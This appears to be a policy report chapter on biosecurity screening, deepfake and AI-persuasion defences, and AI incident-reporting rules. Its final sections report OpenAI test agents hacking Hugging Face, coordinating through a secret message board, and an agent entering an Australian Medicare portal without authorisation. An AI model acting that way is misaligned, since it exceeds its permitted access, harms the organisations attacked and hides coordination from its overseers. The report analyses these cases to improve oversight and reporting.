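Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, is not convinced that the fix will be enough. The Washington Times (2025) reports that he and his colleagues ask whether it is easier to get a language model to design a new harmful function or to use AI to detect one that nobody has seen before, and he does not claim to know the answer.

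Some researchers want screening software to predict what a sequence does, as well as check what it resembles. This might catch unfamiliar threats, but poor predictions would cause more false alarms. Buyers and regulators also need a way to compare products. *BioFirewall* reports that the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit, is working on standards and that other researchers are comparing tools on a dataset from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Because methods for designing sequences keep improving, a screening system that passed such a test in 2025 would need regular retesting with new tests.

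### What the law requires

In the United States, binding rules on DNA screening apply mainly to federally funded research. A 2024 framework tied screening to federal funding, and the AI Action Plan proposed enforcing the requirement instead of relying on institutions to vouch for themselves. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that a newer policy covers scientists with federal grants and that Congress still has to act to cover everyone else. A private company using its own money can therefore still buy from a provider that does not screen.

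A bill before Congress would close this gap. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026. The act would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make DNA companies screen their orders and customers, and it would give NIST a place to test biosecurity tools. California's Assembly Bill 1864 seeks similar rules within the state. Gammack supports national rules because, if state laws differed, customers could easily avoid them by ordering from elsewhere.

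Companies in the United Kingdom follow voluntary government guidance from October 2024 on screening DNA orders. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would require companies throughout the European Union to screen these orders. The proposal will not be binding until the European Parliament and the member states agree on it. Several countries already have laws that control who may keep certain dangerous pathogens, but those laws do not require companies to check DNA orders.

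American law could also affect companies abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that if foreign companies must screen to sell in the United States, many will do so for all their customers. This would be faster than negotiating a treaty. The law would have little effect on a company with no American customers, which might attract the buyers other companies turn away.

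### Finding an outbreak early

If someone gets past the checks and secretly releases a pathogen, the first sign may be patients with ordinary symptoms. Harvard University's Belfer Center finds that health systems often identify a threat only after it has begun to spread. For this reason, the Center for Global Security Research's *Biosecurity 2026 CGSR Workshop Summary Report* (2026) treats detection as central, along with attribution (working out who was responsible). It concludes that the technologies for a strong defence are "now largely available" but that nobody has joined them into one system.

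A short delay can make an outbreak much harder to contain. If infections double every four days, an outbreak of 200 people grows to 1,600 in 12 days. If each infected person has had 15 close contacts, health workers then have to find up to 24,000 people instead of 3,000.

Testing sewage can reveal an outbreak sooner, because infected people often shed a virus's genetic material before they see a doctor or without ever feeling ill. One sample can cover a whole district at a small fraction of the cost of testing its residents. In 2022, British health officials found poliovirus in London's sewage before anyone had become paralysed, and they offered children an extra dose of vaccine. In New York State the same year, the first sign of the virus was a man's paralysis. Laboratories then tested sewage samples that had been collected to monitor COVID-19 but never tested for polio, and they found poliovirus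 in samples taken before his diagnosis.

Tests for listed pathogens can miss an organism that nobody thought to look for. Metagenomic sequencing can reveal such an organism because it reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample. It costs more than testing for listed pathogens, and a new virus may account for only a tiny part of the genetic material in sewage, so it might escape notice until many people are infected. Sewage sampling also cannot identify who is ill, and it provides little information about places without sewers. Air samples from airports or hospitals and sequencing of patient samples could fill some of these gaps.

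Before buying equipment, a health ministry should decide who receives an alarm, who confirms it, and what they may do that day. It could test this plan by sending laboratories harmless marked samples without warning and timing the response.

### Slowing the spread and treating people

Contact tracing and quarantine can start before a vaccine exists. Health workers ask infected people to name their contacts, then ask those contacts to stay at home. These methods ended the SARS outbreak of 2003 within months, after about 8,100 cases and 774 deaths. They worked much less well against COVID-19, partly because people infected others before developing symptoms themselves.

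Whether contact tracing can stop an outbreak depends partly on how soon infected people become infectious. Suppose each infected person would infect three others, and tracers reach 80 per cent of those at risk of passing the disease on. If quarantine begins early enough to prevent 90 per cent of the infections those people would cause, each case leads to 0.84 new ones on average and the outbreak shrinks. If people become infectious sooner and quarantine prevents only 75 per cent, each case leads to 1.2 and the outbreak keeps growing. Tracing can still slow the outbreak in the second case, but other measures are needed to stop it.

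Stockpiles help when a treatment already exists, but only if people take it. After someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists in 2001, health officials advised about 10,000 people to take antibiotics for 60 days. There was enough medicine, but the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that only 44 per cent of people kept to the course.

The main difficulty with a new pathogen is the wait for a vaccine. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020. The first volunteer received an experimental vaccine about nine weeks later, but Britain did not authorise one until 2 December, 326 days after the genome was published. Trials and production took most of that time. The American government had committed more than $10 billion to the effort, partly to pay for manufacturing before anyone knew which vaccines would work.

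The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international organisation that funds vaccines, wants to cut this time to 100 days. AI may help design a vaccine or choose which drugs to test. But even designing a vaccine instantly would have saved only a few weeks in 2020, so much of the time saved has to come from preparing trials and factories in advance.

Policy can also leave a country less prepared. Graham and colleagues record that in August 2025 the US health department ended 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, the type that reached volunteers in nine weeks. The department said that these vaccines did not protect well against upper-airway infections and that it would support other types with stronger safety records. Even if the department is right about ordinary respiratory infections, ending the projects reduces the country's capacity to respond quickly to an unfamiliar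 one.

### Whether attackers have the advantage

Bengio and colleagues write that, according to one study, attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and AI may increase it. Casey Aveggio and colleagues published the study, *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology*, in August 2025 at RAND, an American research organisation. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (Turner, 2025) summarises the study's five comparisons between attackers and defenders, of which four favour attackers and one favours defenders. The last column of the table adds a consideration on the other side of each comparison. The consideration about cheaper technology and AI comes from Turner's summary.

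| Comparison | Aveggio and colleagues' argument | Consideration on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Pathogens multiply by themselves, while vaccines need testing, approval and production | Some agents, such as anthrax, hardly spread between people |
| Cost | Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while defence costs billions | Most of the spending also protects against natural outbreaks |
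| Number of threats | Attackers choose one of more than 1,500 known human pathogens, or a new variant | Clean indoor air and quarantine work against many of them |
| Room for failure | Attackers can try again, while one failure of defence may be catastrophic | A failed attempt can expose the attacker |
| Tools and knowledge | Defenders have more money and can work openly | Cheaper technology and AI may reduce this advantage |

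The cost comparison looks less one-sided when it includes natural disease. Graham and colleagues cite a World Bank chapter's estimate of a roughly 50 per cent chance of another pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 over the next 25 years, or about 2.7 per cent a year.

Glenn Cross and Seth Carus are more sceptical about the threat. Their October 2025 article, also in Graham and colleagues' bibliography, concerns state weapons programmes and is not a reply to RAND. They accept that AI can lower some barriers but argue that the largest remaining barriers are testing a weapon in the real world and delivering it. They would focus intelligence and defence on a few capable and motivated states.

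The historical record gives their scepticism some support. A study of terrorism between 1970 and 2019 counted 33 biological attacks, which caused 9 deaths and 806 injuries. These made up 0.02 per cent of all recorded terrorist attacks, so if biology gives attackers an advantage, few have managed to use it. But the count leaves out unrecognised attacks, and it ends before attackers could ask an AI model for help. By the rule about quiet years, 50 years without a catastrophic attack are also compatible with a yearly risk as high as 6 per cent.

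The RAND study is therefore better evidence that a contagious pathogen would be hard to stop once released than that attacks are likely. It also does not focus on AI, so the suggestion that AI will make matters worse needs separate evidence. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agrees that attack and defence are unequal in biology but considers it "conceivable" that future technology could shift the balance towards defence.

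Measures that work without identifying the pathogen seem the most promising way to achieve that shift, because they reduce the advantage an attacker gains by choosing the pathogen. Turner lists disinfection of air and surfaces, rapid diagnosis and faster approval of treatments. Bengio and colleagues add drugs that act against many viruses. For example, a ventilation system that removes half of the infectious particles from a classroom works from the first day of an outbreak, before anyone has sequenced the virus or begun work on a vaccine.

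## Limiting harm from synthetic media and AI-assisted fraud

Many protections against synthetic media (text, images, sound or video that AI has produced or altered) depend on someone recognising the fake, which is becoming harder. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker in 80 per cent of cases.

The International AI Safety Report covers synthetic media, crime and manipulation in a single row of its table of resilience measures. Media literacy and disclosure help people resist deception, detection and labelling help absorb it, corrections help with recovery, and legal liability helps society adapt. The row doesn't include checks on payments, although the report describes executives who authorised transfers of millions to fraudsters. Such checks are probably the most useful measure against fraud, because they can work even when the fake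 is perfect.

### Teaching people to spot fakes

*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) tested five short lessons on AI-generated images. The study recruited 1,200 Americans and analysed answers from 1,112, who each judged ten fake images and five real ones. Without a lesson, people recognised 61.3 per cent of the fakes. A written list of common errors, such as merged fingers and wrong shadows, raised this to 68.8 per cent, and a list with example pictures raised it to 74.3 per cent. The other three lessons (a game, practice with feedback, and an explanation of how image generators work) made no significant difference.

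Two weeks later, 764 of the participants took a second test, and none of the lessons still had a significant effect. The group that had seen example pictures scored about five points higher than the group without a lesson, so some benefit may have lasted, but the study was too small to confirm it. The lessons may also become outdated quickly, because newer image generators make fewer of the errors that the lessons describe.

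Literacy lessons can also lead people to distrust true content. In the same study, people who had seen the example pictures recognised 80 per cent of the real images, compared with 84 per cent for people without a lesson. According to the abstract, trust in real images was maintained, but the statistical test was inconclusive and did not rule out a drop of about nine percentage points.

Even a small drop in accuracy on real images matters, because most images people see are real. If ten in every 1,000 images were fake, the lesson with examples would help someone catch about one more fake. If the four-point drop is a true effect, the lesson would also lead them to reject about 39 more real images.

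Media literacy lessons that are not about AI can also make people doubt accurate information. In *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism*, Lyons, King and Kaphingst (2024) gave a short lesson on health news to some of a sample of 1,200 Americans, and it made them more sceptical of accurate cancer news as well as inaccurate news. One explanation, from *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience*, is that people normally assume that what others tell them is true, and a lesson that makes them suspicious can weaken this assumption for every message.

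The extra distrust of real material may be smaller than it looks in some experiments. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, cites a meta-analysis which found that teaching people about manipulation techniques in advance improves their overall ability to tell true from false. Some of this distrust may come from tests that contain more false items than true ones, and Geissler and colleagues used twice as many fake images as real ones. A school that pilots a lesson should therefore test it on mostly real material and count both the fakes that students believe and the real items they reject.

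### Persuasion that needs no falsehood

Someone who has learned to spot false claims can still be misled by true ones if the speaker leaves out everything that supports the other side. This matters more as AI gets better at arguing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues), a preprint that first appeared in June 2026, compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

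The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They moved people's views on British policy questions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about a neutral subject. AI moved people's views 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Some of the debaters then spent about eight hours studying how the AI argued, but this did not close the gap.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. People whose partner made a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think the partner had lied.

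Training might help people notice more of the false claims. But if accurate claims persuade just as well, a campaign could use only true facts that favour its side, and a reader looking for falsehoods would find none. The accuracy of the AI's claims varied widely between models, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this possibility directly by running a version in which every claim was true.

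The effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered a second survey five to ten months later. This decline is reassuring about a single conversation, but a campaign that talks to voters in the week before an election needs the effect to last only a few days.

Warning people about the motives behind AI output may suit this problem better than teaching them about its errors. In two experiments, Orchinik and Rand (2026, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*) had 3,208 Americans talk to an AI model instructed to change their minds on a political question. Some first read a short warning that people can prompt AI to persuade and that it may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in their attitudes by 48 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 60 per cent). Telling people which side the model would argue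 for added no measurable protection.

The warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally, so it may avoid some of the drawbacks of literacy lessons. However, the reduction it did produce was only about two points on a 100-point scale, measured immediately after the conversation. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed. It also leaves open whether the warning would make people resist good advice, for example about a vaccine.

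If the same proportional reduction applied to the debating experiment, AI's effect would fall from about 13 points to just under 7, slightly less than the debaters achieved without a warning, but nobody has tested this. The operator of a persuasive chatbot has no reason to display the warning, so a school, an election authority or a platform would have to deliver it beforehand, and its effect would have to last until people used the chatbot.

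### Detection, labels and corrections

Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which tools for detecting AI-generated content performed about 50 per cent worse on real-world deepfakes than on the datasets developers normally use to test them. Skilled people can also remove watermarks, the hidden signals that mark content as AI-generated. For sexual images, the Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, reports that the methods are comparatively mature but that companies have not agreed on standards or adopted them widely. A platform can use imperfect detection to sort large numbers of images for review, but a finance department should not approve a payment just because software failed to find a fake.

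*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with 673 people in total. Participants watched a deepfake in which someone appeared to confess to a crime or a moral wrong, and the video continued to influence those who had read a warning correctly labelling it as fake. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports a related experiment with a fake witness, in which giving people further reasons to doubt the witness did not make the warning more effective.

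Vague warnings about deepfakes can lead people to distrust real videos. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, researchers told participants that at least one of the videos was a deepfake. Only 21.6 per cent flagged just the one fake among five videos, while nearly half flagged more than one video. Labels should therefore identify the specific video that is fake, rather than warn generally that some videos are.

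These results suggest that a correction will rarely undo all the damage, but an organisation can limit it by preparing. Suppose a fake video shows a bank's chief executive saying the bank is running out of money. The bank could send a notice through its own app, call its regulator and largest clients, and brief journalists. The notice should explain what is false, confirm that withdrawals are working normally, and tell customers where to check later announcements. It does not need to show the video again. The bank can rehearse this response and measure how long it takes to reach 90 per cent of its customers.

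A fraud victim should first contact the bank that sent the money, because the receiving bank may still be able to freeze it. Employees will report sooner if they do not expect punishment. Bengio and colleagues note that embarrassment already discourages people and institutions from reporting AI-enabled fraud.

### Checks that work without spotting the fake

A company can verify a payment request without judging whether a voice or face is real. Three procedures are common:

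- With a call-back, the employee ends the conversation and telephones the supposed sender on a number that the company had on file before the request arrived. A number in the message itself is useless, because the fraudster may have supplied it.
- With two-person approval, one employee prepares a payment and another must release it. The second person should check the request separately, since two people on the same fake call may both believe it.
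- With a payment delay, the bank or company holds a large payment to a new account for a day or more. British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 extra hours since October 2024.

A fraud in Hong Kong shows how these procedures differ. Police described the case in early 2024, and the engineering company Arup later confirmed that it was the victim. An employee received a message about a secret transaction that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of them fake. The employee transferred HK$200 million (about US$26 million) to five bank accounts in 15 transactions, and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

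| Procedure | Likely effect in the Arup case |
|---|---|
| Call-back to the chief financial officer before the first transfer | Stops the fraud, because the real officer had made no such request |
| Two-person approval | Stops it if the second person checks separately, but may fail if that person joins the fake call |
| 24-hour hold on payments to new accounts | Gains time, but stops the fraud only if someone uses the time to check |

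The call-back is the most reliable of the three, and contact with head office did eventually expose the fraud. If the transfers were equal in size, each was worth about HK$13 million, or 7 per cent of the total, so even a call after the first transfer would have saved most of the money.

The employee was right to be suspicious at first, but the video call overcame that suspicion, so better training in spotting phishing might have changed nothing. Call-backs have to be compulsory because someone whom a fraudster has convinced sees no need to check. The company's payment system could block payments to a new account until a second employee has recorded the call-back. Persuasive AI would then be less of a threat, because the procedure does not depend on employees staying suspicious.

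Call-backs take little time. If a company makes 2,000 payments a month and 40 go to new accounts, a ten-minute call for each of those 40 takes less than seven hours in total. Fraudsters may try to get around the procedure, for instance by asking the company to update a supplier's telephone number weeks before they send a false invoice. The company therefore also needs to confirm requests to change contact details by calling the old number.

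Families can use the same method. A parent who hears a child's voice asking for money can hang up and ring the child's usual number. Asking a question that only the real person could answer may also work. In 2024, a caller who sounded like Ferrari's chief executive hung up when another Ferrari executive asked him which book he had recently recommended. But both checks depend on the person becoming suspicious first.

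Checking the recipient also helps when the argument for paying is true. Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus that they could donate to Save the Children. Conversations with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for conversations with professional fundraisers. A fraudster could use equally accurate facts about children in need and change only the account number. Donors can avoid this by paying through the charity's own website.

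### Liability and bans

Fraud was illegal before AI, and fraudsters are often anonymous or abroad, so new penalties for them may achieve little. Governments can instead require companies that could stop a fraud to share the loss. Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have generally had to reimburse people tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. The rule also covers very small businesses and charities, but it would not cover a company as large as Arup.

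A bank that bears part of the loss from fraud has a reason to check payments. If a £10,000 payment has a 2 per cent chance of being fraudulent and the bank would bear half the loss, its expected loss is £100, which is much more than the cost of telephoning the customer.

Disclosure rules have a narrower effect. The European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial, but it exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity. Honest advertisers and broadcasters will probably comply, but fraudsters will not.

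Disclosure and correction do little against fake sexual images, which harm the people they depict even when every viewer knows they are fake. Lawmakers have therefore turned to removing and banning them. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. According to the National Law Review, an amendment to the EU's AI Act that entered into force in July 2026 bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026.

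These bans are easiest to enforce against companies that sell "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into sexual images, because these companies need customers and a way to take payment. The bans are much harder to enforce against someone who runs an open-weight image generator at home.

Counting fines would show how active regulators are, but not whether fewer people suffer this abuse. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2 per cent said someone had made intimate images of them without consent. Surveys of that size in the EU before and after the ban could detect a fall from 2.2 per cent to about 1.8 per cent. To attribute the fall to the ban, researchers would also need to compare it with the trend in similar countries without one.

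## Reporting and sharing incidents

Surveys of victims can show how common a harm is, but preventing more cases also requires knowing how earlier ones happened. Incident reporting is meant to provide that information. In the glossary of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues define it as documenting and sharing cases in which an AI system failed or was misused in a potentially harmful way.

They expect such records to help governments forecast risks and pilot and revise measures. Suppose a financial regulator collects 100 reports of fraud with cloned voices. The reports confirm that the risk is real, and if 80 of the victims are small firms, they also show who bears it. If 60 of those firms had a call-back rule that employees skipped, the regulator learns that payment systems should enforce the rule and that more training in spotting fakes would probably achieve little. Collecting such reports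 is part of the "observe" step in the observe-orient-decide-act loop.

Bengio and colleagues write that, for most AI risks, there is still little systematic data on how common or severe the harms are. They suggest that legal and practical ways for AI developers, critical infrastructure operators and public authorities to share data, including across borders, would help, but they do not design any.

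### Reports to authorities, confidential sharing and public databases

People use "incident reporting" for three arrangements that do different jobs.

Companies send mandatory reports to an authority that can ask questions and, in some cases, impose a fine. These reports cover a small number of serious events, and the public may never see them.

Companies and defenders who face the same attackers confidentially share details that criminals could also use, such as the wording of a request that gets past a model's safeguards or the accounts that sent it. These details can lose their value within days, so speed matters more than completeness. Banks and power companies have long had sector groups for sharing information about cyber threats, and Bengio and colleagues name the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as a go-between for AI developers.

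The public AI Incident Database collects mainly press reports, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public monitor that searches the news automatically. Planners can use both to see what kinds of harm have occurred and check whether a proposed measure would have helped in real cases. Because both rely heavily on news coverage, they are a poor guide to how often harm occurs. An attack by a famous company's AI agents gets coverage around the world, while a pensioner who loses £2,000 to a cloned voice may not even tell their family. A doubling of entries in a year may reflect twice as much harm or greater interest from journalists.

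None of these arrangements can replace the others. For example, a database does not oblige a company to explain a failure, and an authority that holds confidential reports can warn a hospital only if the law allows it to share the details.

### What aviation and software can teach

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines flight approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made much the same descent and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

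The crash helped lead to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has accepted confidential reports of mistakes and hazards from pilots and other aviation workers since 1976. NASA runs the system and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces aviation rules, so pilots do not have to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA removes names before publishing anything. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. Accidents must be reported to independent investigators under separate rules.

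Anonymity would be harder to achieve in AI than in aviation. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI was drafted on the assumption that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, so readers could often guess which company an anonymous report described. A pilot also knows first-hand what went wrong in the cockpit, whereas much of the evidence about an AI incident is in logs that the company owns.

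Software has its own custom for handling dangerous information. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and publishes it later, often after 90 days, whether or not the maker has fixed it. The delay gives the maker time to write a patch, and the deadline discourages it from doing nothing. (Users then have to install the patch before attackers work out the flaw from it.)

Reporting a flaw privately before publishing it suits a hosted model, because the developer can fix the model for everyone. With an open-weight model, the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded, so the delay before publication is useful mainly for strengthening protections outside the model. An attack that works on one model may also work on others, so the person who finds it may have to warn a dozen developers.

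### Choosing what to report, and how fast

The 2026 edition defines an incident in two ways. The glossary definition includes potentially harmful failures, but the one in a table of governance practices covers only cases in which AI "has caused direct or indirect harm". Under the narrower definition, nobody would need to record that an agent had broken into a hospital's network if staff stopped the agent before it changed anything.

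Near misses are more common than serious incidents, which makes it easier to tell whether a safety measure works. Suppose serious incidents happen four times a year on average, with 100 near misses for each, and a new measure halves both. Two serious incidents the following year would be weak evidence of improvement, since there would be a 24 per cent chance of two or fewer even if nothing had changed. A fall from 400 near misses to 200 would be clear evidence, provided people still reported them as readily as before.

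A workable rule might require developers to report dangerous behaviour in a test only if nobody was trying to provoke it or it affected a computer outside the company. Developers run many tests specifically to provoke bad behaviour, and an authority that received all the results would struggle to find the important ones.

The European code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Companies do not have to report a near miss on its own, but they do have to include near misses as background when they report a serious incident.

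The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes about, meaning that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, by helping to make a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control;
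- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can apply before anyone has been harmed. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same list. An earlier version of the bill also covered a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested, if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, which brought key definitions closer to California's but kept a much shorter deadline.

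A short deadline gets a warning out sooner, but the first report will contain gaps and mistakes. Lawmakers can deal with this by asking for a few facts quickly and the rest later. Under the European code, the first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. Within 60 days of resolving it, the company sends a final report that includes the root cause. California and New York let developers amend a report but do not require regular updates.

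### The rules and their deadlines

*Section 1422 Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026) gives New York's deadline. The table compares that deadline with the other rules and with two arrangements that impose no duty on companies.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most advanced general-purpose models | A serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to health, property or the environment | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
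| EU Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the Act | A model's known or reasonably suspected role in: serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious cybersecurity breach; a death; or serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | Respectively 2, 5, 10 and 15 days after the company becomes aware of the model's role | The same |
| California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | The four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police |
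| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | The same four | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that one occurred; 24 hours as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; in the 24-hour case, as in California |
| OECD common reporting framework, 2025 | An incident that someone chooses to record | None | No fixed recipient; it offers a shared format with 29 items, seven of them mandatory |
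| US-China incident channel, announced 25 September 2026 | Not specified | Not specified | The other government |

Article 73 of the AI Act also sets separate reporting duties for providers of AI systems in high-risk uses. Unlike the laws, the OECD framework makes records from different countries comparable. If one country files a case under "fraud" and another files a similar case under "synthetic media", the two can't be counted together.

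All the company deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, which may be long after it happened, so a company that rarely examines its logs will have fewer incidents to report. The European code partly addresses this by asking companies to keep track of relevant information before anything goes wrong, because records may otherwise be lost or overwritten. It also asks them to look for incidents in police and media reports, research papers and public databases, and to tell users how to report incidents to the company or the authorities.

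In California and New York, members of the public can also report incidents. The state offices must review reports from developers, but they can choose whether to review those from the public.

The public will learn little from either state's incident reports, which are exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The offices will publish only anonymous, combined information once a year, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. With only a handful of incidents, any summary detailed enough for defenders to use will also let readers identify the company.

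Companies may also fear that a report will be used against them. The European code states that a signatory's report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A law firm's guide, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, compares this with the EU's data protection rules, under which reporting a breach does not automatically lead to a penalty, but notes that it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice. New York instead penalises failure to report, and can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the first fine would be at most 0.2 per cent of revenue, and a company worried about lawsuits or its reputation might risk it.

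Employees also need protection, because they may know of an incident that their managers would prefer not to report. Companies that sign the European code commit to promoting a healthy risk culture. One sign of this listed in the code is that a company does not retaliate against staff who give authorities information about systemic risks. The code's drafters also recommended a dedicated channel for whistleblowers at the AI Office.

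### The Hugging Face case

AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company did not yet know who was responsible, but it had reported the attack to the police and advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity.

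According to the programmer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that same day, 20 July, apparently unaware of its own role. It asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI went public the next day.

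Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts the delay from the start of the attack, but nine of those days passed before OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents. A shorter reporting deadline would not have helped, though better monitoring of those agents might have.

The table shows when reports would have been due in this case and in the Australian one. The Australian deadlines run from 12 August, the latest date on which OpenAI could have learned of the access.

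| Rule | Hugging Face: OpenAI aware on 20 July | Medicare: OpenAI aware by 12 August |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | By 25 July, if the breach counts as serious | By 17 August, on the same condition |
| California's SB 53 | By 4 August, but only if the agents deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes | By 27 August, on the same condition, which seems less likely to apply |
| New York's RAISE Act, had it been in force | By 23 July, on the same condition as in California | By 15 August, on the same condition |
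| OECD framework | No duty | No duty |
| US-China channel | Not yet announced, and no duty on companies | The same |

The AI Act itself would have required a report without undue delay if the attack met its definition of a serious incident. It is also uncertain how far European rules apply to a test inside an American company. The code covers a model's whole life, including development, which supports a duty to report, but the harm in the Medicare case occurred in Australia.

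The Hugging Face attack does not fit California's list well. No one has reported any injuries, or damage close to $1 billion, so only the trigger about deceiving the developer could apply. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes agents that used a secret message board to coordinate the attack. OpenAI could argue that secrecy is not deception, or that the attack did not materially increase catastrophic risk. The exemption for tests probably would not help OpenAI, because a test of hacking skill is not designed to make a model deceive its developer. When experts can disagree about whether such a prominent incident qualifies, a company under pressure is likely to choose the interpretation that lets it avoid reporting.

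In this case, OpenAI publicly disclosed its role before any of the deadlines. This would not have replaced a report to the authorities, who could have asked questions that the public announcement left unanswered.

The first public account also needed correcting. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a personal blog post by Dubach, reports that Hugging Face added a detailed reconstruction on 27 July and later corrected its statements about the length of the attack and the data. On 30 July it corrected its description of third parties' role. Users could still act on the 16 July notice, because the advice to replace their tokens did not depend on those details.

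OpenAI released a 37-page technical report on 26 August, alongside a 91-page analysis by two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research. According to Fortune, OpenAI had asked the groups to examine only 7 to 13 July. An aviation investigator would choose which dates to examine, and could study why OpenAI took until 20 July to recognise its own agents' work. Even with this limit, the groups' analysis is far more informative than a one-line anonymous entry in a yearly summary.

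### The Australian Medicare case

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that, during an internal test, the agent was looking for information on medicine spending. It viewed internal file names and aggregate statistics that were not public. Neither the government nor OpenAI has found evidence that it opened patients' records. The incident may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

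OpenAI had logged the incident by 12 August, according to documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a public inbox. The email came 84 days after the access. OpenAI took up to 55 days to notice the access and at least 29 more to report it. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* adds that Services Australia, which received the email, informed the country's cyber security centre on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

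Even the European code's five-day deadline would have applied only to the second part of the delay. A report by 17 August would have come 24 days before the email, but it would have gone to the AI Office. None of the rules in the table requires a developer to tell the organisation whose computers the agent entered. California and New York officials may pass reports to certain other public bodies, but neither law requires them to contact that organisation.

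This is the most serious gap in the rules, because the victim is often the only one who can limit the damage. If Services Australia kept its access logs for 60 days, a warning on 17 August would have arrived on the last day it could look up what the agent had done, and the email of 10 September would have come more than three weeks too late.

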